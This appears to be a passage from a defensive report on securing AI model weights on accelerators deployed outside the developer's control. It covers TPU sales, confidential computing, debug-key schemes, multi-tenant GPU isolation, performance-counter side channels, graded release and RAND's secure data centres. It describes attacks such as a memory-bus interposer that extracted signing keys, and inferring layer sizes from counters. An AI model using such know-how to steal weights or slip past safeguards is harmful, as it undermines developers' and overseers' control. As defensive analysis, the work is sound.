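Until 2026, outsiders mainly used Google's TPUs by renting time on Google Cloud. Network World's *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* reports that in April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, raised the possibility of selling them. In July, finance chief Anat Ashkenazi said Google had delivered TPUs to customers' data centres for the first time in the second quarter, but she didn't name the customers.

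IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* names Anthropic as one buyer and says Google also sells through a cloud joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone. It cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that Google will sell 3.2 gigawatts of TPU systems in 2027. If each chip used one kilowatt, including cooling, that would be about three million chips.

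Meta also runs AI services on TPUs, but the chips may still be in Google's buildings. Despite its title, Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* says that their location is unclear and that Meta reportedly signed a rental agreement.

These sales also change who the chip's protections must keep out. A model developer that buys TPUs for its own data centre is also the operator, so the operator has no reason to steal the weights. But Google, which makes the chips, competes with the developer in AI models. A buyer should ask whether Google kept any keys for signed debugging, and which parts of the chip those keys unlock.

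In November 2026, Google announced the TPU 8tx, which ETV Bharat's *Google Challenges Nvidia With Two New Specialised TPU Systems* (2026) describes as built for regulated companies and governments. It combines an existing TPU with an AMD processor that supports confidential computing. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, AMD says the weights stay encrypted in host memory and in transit, with hardware isolation while the TPU runs. This claim doesn't cover encryption in HBM. According to Google's documentation, customers still couldn't attach TPUs to confidential virtual machines, so the TPUs delivered earlier in the year probably lacked the 8tx's protection. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* gives no shipping date for the 8tx.

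The 8tx's processor belongs to AMD's Zen 5 generation, from which Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys by tapping the memory bus. This attack matters less in Google's own data centres, where Google controls who can reach the memory modules, than it would on a customer's premises.

Closed models are also moving to hardware that their developers don't control. Nvidia's reference architecture for proprietary models sets out how a developer can use confidential computing to run a model in a customer's cloud account or building without revealing the weights. Selling access over the internet protects the developer's weights, and releasing the weights openly protects the customer's data, but Nvidia argues that only confidential computing protects both. Help Net Security reports that the demand includes sovereign clouds, which keep computing within one country's legal borders. Neither source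 names a customer that runs a closed model this way.

American policy also favours wider distribution. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promotes exporting the "full AI technology stack", including hardware and models, to allied countries, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* in the newsletter elsiejang1. A data centre built under this policy may have an American operator but local technicians, and local courts can order the operator to allow access to the site.

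### What has to replace each lost assumption

| What one operator had | Why it fails at other sites | What must replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded building | The developer doesn't choose the guards | Clearing weights before ports open, locks hardened against faults, encrypted memory |
| Vetted staff | An administrator may want the weights | Confidential computing, joint approval of unlocks |
| Private management network | Each customer configures its own BMCs and DPUs | Limits in the accelerator on what those devices can read, attested firmware |
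| Own repair shop | Failed parts pass through couriers and contractors | Unlocks signed for one chip, after erasure |
| Known location of every chip | Owners sell, lend and lose chips | A register of accepted chips at the key broker |
| Prompt updates | Customers postpone them | A minimum firmware version in the release rule |
| One owner for life | Chips are resold | Ownership keys that each buyer can replace |

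The physical protection a building provides is the hardest to replace. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists protection against interposers on PCIe and DDR memory among Nvidia's goals, but excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". Chuang and colleagues built an interposer for DDR5 memory for under $1,000, which suggests that the excluded attacks are cheaper than "sophisticated" implies. A developer that sends weights to another company's building should therefore still ask for locked racks, tamper-evident seals and supervised maintenance.

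At least one Nvidia server card, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory, according to Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions* release notes (2025). That memory is outside the GPU's package, so it is easier to probe than HBM.

Nvidia points out that an operator can't assume a tenant's program is harmless, and confidential computing stops the operator from looking inside it. The operator therefore has to restrict the program from outside, using network rules and the IOMMU's address filter to limit what it can reach.

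### How many chips one stolen key opens

Suppose that a maker sells 100,000 accelerators to 20 operators, 5,000 to each. A thief steals one private key for signed debugging. The number of chips it opens depends on how the maker divided the keys:

| Scheme | Key pairs | Chips opened by one stolen key | Main cost in key handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One global key | 1 | 100,000 (100%) | One very well-guarded signing service |
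| One key per operator | 20 | 5,000 (5%) | Assigning each chip to an operator before sealing its fuses |
| One key per device | 100,000 | 1 (0.001%) | Creating, backing up and finding the right key for each chip |

Caliptra has no way to revoke a debug key, so if one leaked, a cautious owner might replace every chip it exposed. At an illustrative $30,000 per chip, replacement would cost $3 billion with a global key, $150 million with a key per operator and $30,000 with a key per device.

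Device keys limit the damage from a theft only if the maker spreads them over separately guarded modules. The private keys in a Caliptra debug key pair take up about 4,900 bytes, so those for 100,000 chips fit in less than 500 megabytes. If they are all stored together, a thief who copies them can open every chip, just as with a global key. Calculating all the keys from one master secret has the same weakness. With ten modules of 10,000 keys each, a break-in at one exposes 10 per cent of the chips.

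The number of exposed chips is also a poor measure of the risk to a model. If every chip holds the same weights, and its clearing circuit fails or doesn't exist, a thief needs to open only one. Suppose that each key holder has a 1 per cent chance of losing its key in a year, independently of the others. With a single global holder, the chance of a theft is 1 per cent. With 20 operators each holding their own key, the chance of at least one theft is

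1 − 0.99^20 = 18 per cent.

The average number of chips exposed per year is 1,000 in both cases. Dividing the key among operators makes the worst theft smaller but gives thieves more places to try.

A thief with a global key can choose the least guarded of the 20 sites, whereas a thief with one operator's key can unlock only that operator's chips. But an insider at the operator may already have access to those chips. It is probably better to create a key for each operator but have the maker keep all 20 keys, in separate modules, and require the operator's signed approval for each unlock. The developer can reduce the remaining risk by not sending its best model to every site.

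### Several tenants on one machine

An operator can divide a server among tenants in several ways. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) splits one GPU into as many as seven parts, each with its own share of memory and processing units. Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs run on a GPU at once, with less separation between them. Nvidia's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025) lists both as unsupported in confidential mode, so a tenant whose model needs only a seventh of a GPU must rent a whole one to use that mode.

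Tenants can still share a server. According to Nvidia's August 2025 release notes, one server can now run several confidential virtual machines, each with its own GPU. Large models need several GPUs working together, so NVLink, the link between GPUs, is part of the boundary between tenants.

Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs handle that link differently. In Hopper's Protected PCIe mode, one tenant receives all eight GPUs in the server and the four switches that connect them, which protects the link by keeping other tenants off it. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that NVLink traffic is unencrypted in this mode, which contradicts Jain and colleagues' description of Hopper. Blackwell encrypts NVLink, so tenants can share the switches. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) describes B300 servers that the operator can divide into confidential groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs.

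The operator's software still controls the B300's switches. According to *The Serialized Bridge*, a tenant can verify the processor's attestation, the GPU's confidential mode and the health of the links it can see. That list doesn't include the software that assigns GPUs to groups. If that software makes a mistake, the encryption between GPUs has to keep one tenant from reading another's traffic.

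Nvidia's confidential mode clears a GPU's memory between tenants by requiring a reset before the GPU can start a new encrypted session with the driver. The reset scrubs the memory and destroys the previous session's keys.

That protection applies between virtual machines, but a company may serve many customers from one virtual machine. Nvidia recommends a setting called persistence mode, which keeps the session alive when no program is using the GPU. Jobs in the same virtual machine then run without a reset between them, so the company has to clear the memory itself.

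### Profiling tools and what they reveal

Tenants who want a model to run faster use profiling tools to find out what slows it down. These tools read performance counters, circuits that count events such as memory reads and completed instructions. Another tenant on the same hardware who can read those counters could use them to learn about the model.

Suppose that one layer of a language model has a d × d matrix of 16-bit weights. Reading it once takes 2d² bytes. If the counters show a burst of 134 million bytes, then

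d = √(134,000,000 / 2) ≈ 8,190,

and the neighbour can guess that the real figure is 8,192. Successive bursts could reveal the number and sizes of the layers. They don't reveal the weights, but they show an attacker how to interpret a stolen copy.

According to NVIDIA's *Manage Performance Counters Reference*, only administrators can read the counters by default, even outside confidential mode, but an administrator can open them to every user. NVIDIA's *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM* traces the restriction to a security notice that the company issued in response to the research in *Rendered Insecure*. Granting one tenant profiling access on a shared machine can therefore expose the others, unless the operator gives that tenant its own GPU.

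Confidential mode closes the counters to everyone, and Nvidia provides a separate developer-tools mode that reopens them:

| Feature | Confidential mode | Developer-tools mode |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption between host and GPU | On | On |
| Performance counters | Disabled | Available |
| JTAG | Disabled | No change stated |
| BMC access | Anonymous health data about the card | No change stated |
| Attestation | Passes if the GPU is in order | Fails |
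| Permission to run programs | Normally given after attestation | Already given at start-up |

The last two rows can mislead a tenant. In full confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until the attestation software or the user sets a "ready" bit. In developer-tools mode, that bit is already set, so a tenant who checks only whether the GPU is ready may load real weights while the counters are open. A key broker that requires a valid attestation will refuse to release the key, because the GPU reports its mode and this makes the attestation fail.

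Asad and Grunseid had to turn on this kind of debug access to measure how long each command took, which slowed the GPU. In full confidential mode, Nvidia's Nsight Systems profiler still runs but switches off its GPU tracing, and the standard function for timing GPU work can return negative values. Asad and Grunseid call this a deliberate restriction on precise timing data, which an attacker could use to infer what the GPU is doing. Nvidia writes in its release notes that it may enable the function in a future release. The restriction is incomplete because a program can still read the GPU's global timer.

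The random weights that can stand in for a model during a repair also work for tuning. A developer can tune with them in developer-tools mode, then restart the GPU in full confidential mode to run the real model. For a mixture-of-experts model, the random weights should make each expert run about as often as it does in the real model, since that affects speed.

### Matching weights to classes of site

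A developer doesn't have to choose between sending a model everywhere and sending it nowhere. It can grade its models by the harm their loss would cause, grade sites by how well they resist theft, and configure the key broker to release only permitted combinations. RAND's security levels are a starting point. Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, notes that the report recommends SL4 or SL5 for models with dangerous capabilities. A developer's policy might look like this:

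| Class of site | Weights it may receive | Evidence before release | Recheck | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own high-security site | Any, including the most dangerous | Attestation, independent audit of the site | Hourly attestation, regular attack tests | Developer stops the machines |
| Inspected cloud data centre | Current commercial models | Attestation from registered chips, audit of custody and repairs | Hourly attestation, yearly audit | Broker ends the lease |
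| Customer's premises | Older or smaller models | The same, plus seals and a named custodian | Hourly attestation, more frequent inspections | Broker ends the lease, customer returns or destroys the disks |
| Devices sold to the public | Only weights the developer can afford to lose | Attestation when the device loads the model | At each update | No new models, but copies may survive |

The second and third classes might use the same accelerator with the same firmware. Attestation can't distinguish them because a chip can't report on site security, such as whether guards check visitors' bags. An inspector has to verify site security and sign a certificate with an expiry date, which the broker then checks alongside the attestation. The Weight Custody Manifest lets the developer sign such conditions, although Help Net Security doesn't report a test of site inspections.

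The developer also needs a way to decide whether a site is worth the added risk. If losing a model would cost V and a site has a yearly probability p of leaking it, the expected loss from that site is

L = pV.

If a model is worth $500 million and has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen each year, the expected loss is $5 million a year. A customer who pays $2 million for local deployment doesn't cover that loss. This calculation works for commercial losses if the developer has some basis for estimating the chance of theft. Developers shouldn't use it to decide whether to release a model that could help someone build a weapon, because most of that harm would fall on people outside the contract.

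Withdrawal should matter little in the choice of class, because it doesn't affect a thief who already has a copy. The developer should assign weights to each class as if one site in it will eventually leak them. The developer can move a model to a less secure class later, when newer models or open releases have made it less valuable to steal.

### RAND's secure inference data centres

RAND's August 2026 design would run trained models at a few purpose-built sites that do very little else, whereas graded release adds checks to general-purpose machines in many places. RAND calls its sites secure inference data centres and intends them to resist attacks by the most capable states.

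The design divides the facility into strictly separated parts and connects them through one-way links called data diodes. In an optical diode, for example, one side has a transmitter and the other only a receiver. Requests can enter the part that holds the weights through one diode, and answers can leave through another. An intruder can't use the incoming link to copy anything out, but could still send stolen weights through the outgoing link disguised as answers. That link therefore needs further protection, and RAND proposes formally verified protocols between the separated parts. It also calls for each feature to have a stated purpose and for designers to apply formal methods from the overall concept down to the circuits of the most critical components.

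Steve Comer of RAND had presented similar choices in March. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) start by listing the losses a facility must prevent, then remove every process step and feature the facility can do without. The resulting design has fixed software, no networking, restricted deliveries and very few people on site, and it tolerates delays and interruptions. They conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside".

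This approach avoids several of the problems listed in the earlier table. A site with few staff and no outside repair contractors has fewer people who could misuse a debug port. It can leave a failed accelerator switched off or destroy it on site, so it may never need to unlock a chip that has held weights. The drawback is that the maker would learn less about why its chips fail.

Any cap on outgoing data trades protection against the number of people the site can serve. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* calculates that copying out a 70-billion-parameter model at five kilobits per second would take more than three years. At about four bytes per word fragment, the same link, which carries 625 bytes a second, can send roughly 150 fragments a second, enough for five users reading at 30 fragments a second each. RAND's summary does not give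 a bandwidth limit for its own design.

RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the facilities unsuitable for general use. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It says operators could build them now with proven technologies, but the next steps it recommends are detailed design and prototyping. Nobody has yet shown what a complete facility would cost or how well it would withstand a determined attack.

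### Serving only from the developer's own sites

The simplest alternative is to keep the weights at home and let customers send requests over the internet. The developer needs no foreign guards, inspection certificates or leases, and it can replace a model everywhere in a day or cut off a customer at once. This arrangement also keeps the number of copies small. If each site has a 1 per cent yearly chance of a leak, the yearly chance of losing the model is about 2 per cent with two sites and 18 per cent with 20.

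Those figures assume that the developer's own sites are as safe as anyone else's, which isn't certain. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that found neither existing data centres nor AI laboratories secure enough to stop states from stealing weights. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker says that developers sometimes still store weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this is becoming less common. A model stored this way could be stolen from a laptop even if the customers' data centres are secure.

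A developer's refusal to deploy locally mainly hurts customers who can't send their data away. A hospital may face legal limits on where patient records go, and an emergency service needs a model that works when the network is down. Without a local deployment, these customers will probably run an open model with no restrictions from any developer.

Serving the most dangerous models from a few high-security sites is still the better choice, because attestation can't yet rule out a stolen signing key. RAND's facilities would suit customers such as governments that need those models under their own control and can accept fixed software and delays. Graded release makes more sense for models whose theft would mainly cost the developer money. Even then, a cautious developer would start with one inspected site and an older model, and test all of repair, recheck and withdrawal before adding a second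 site.
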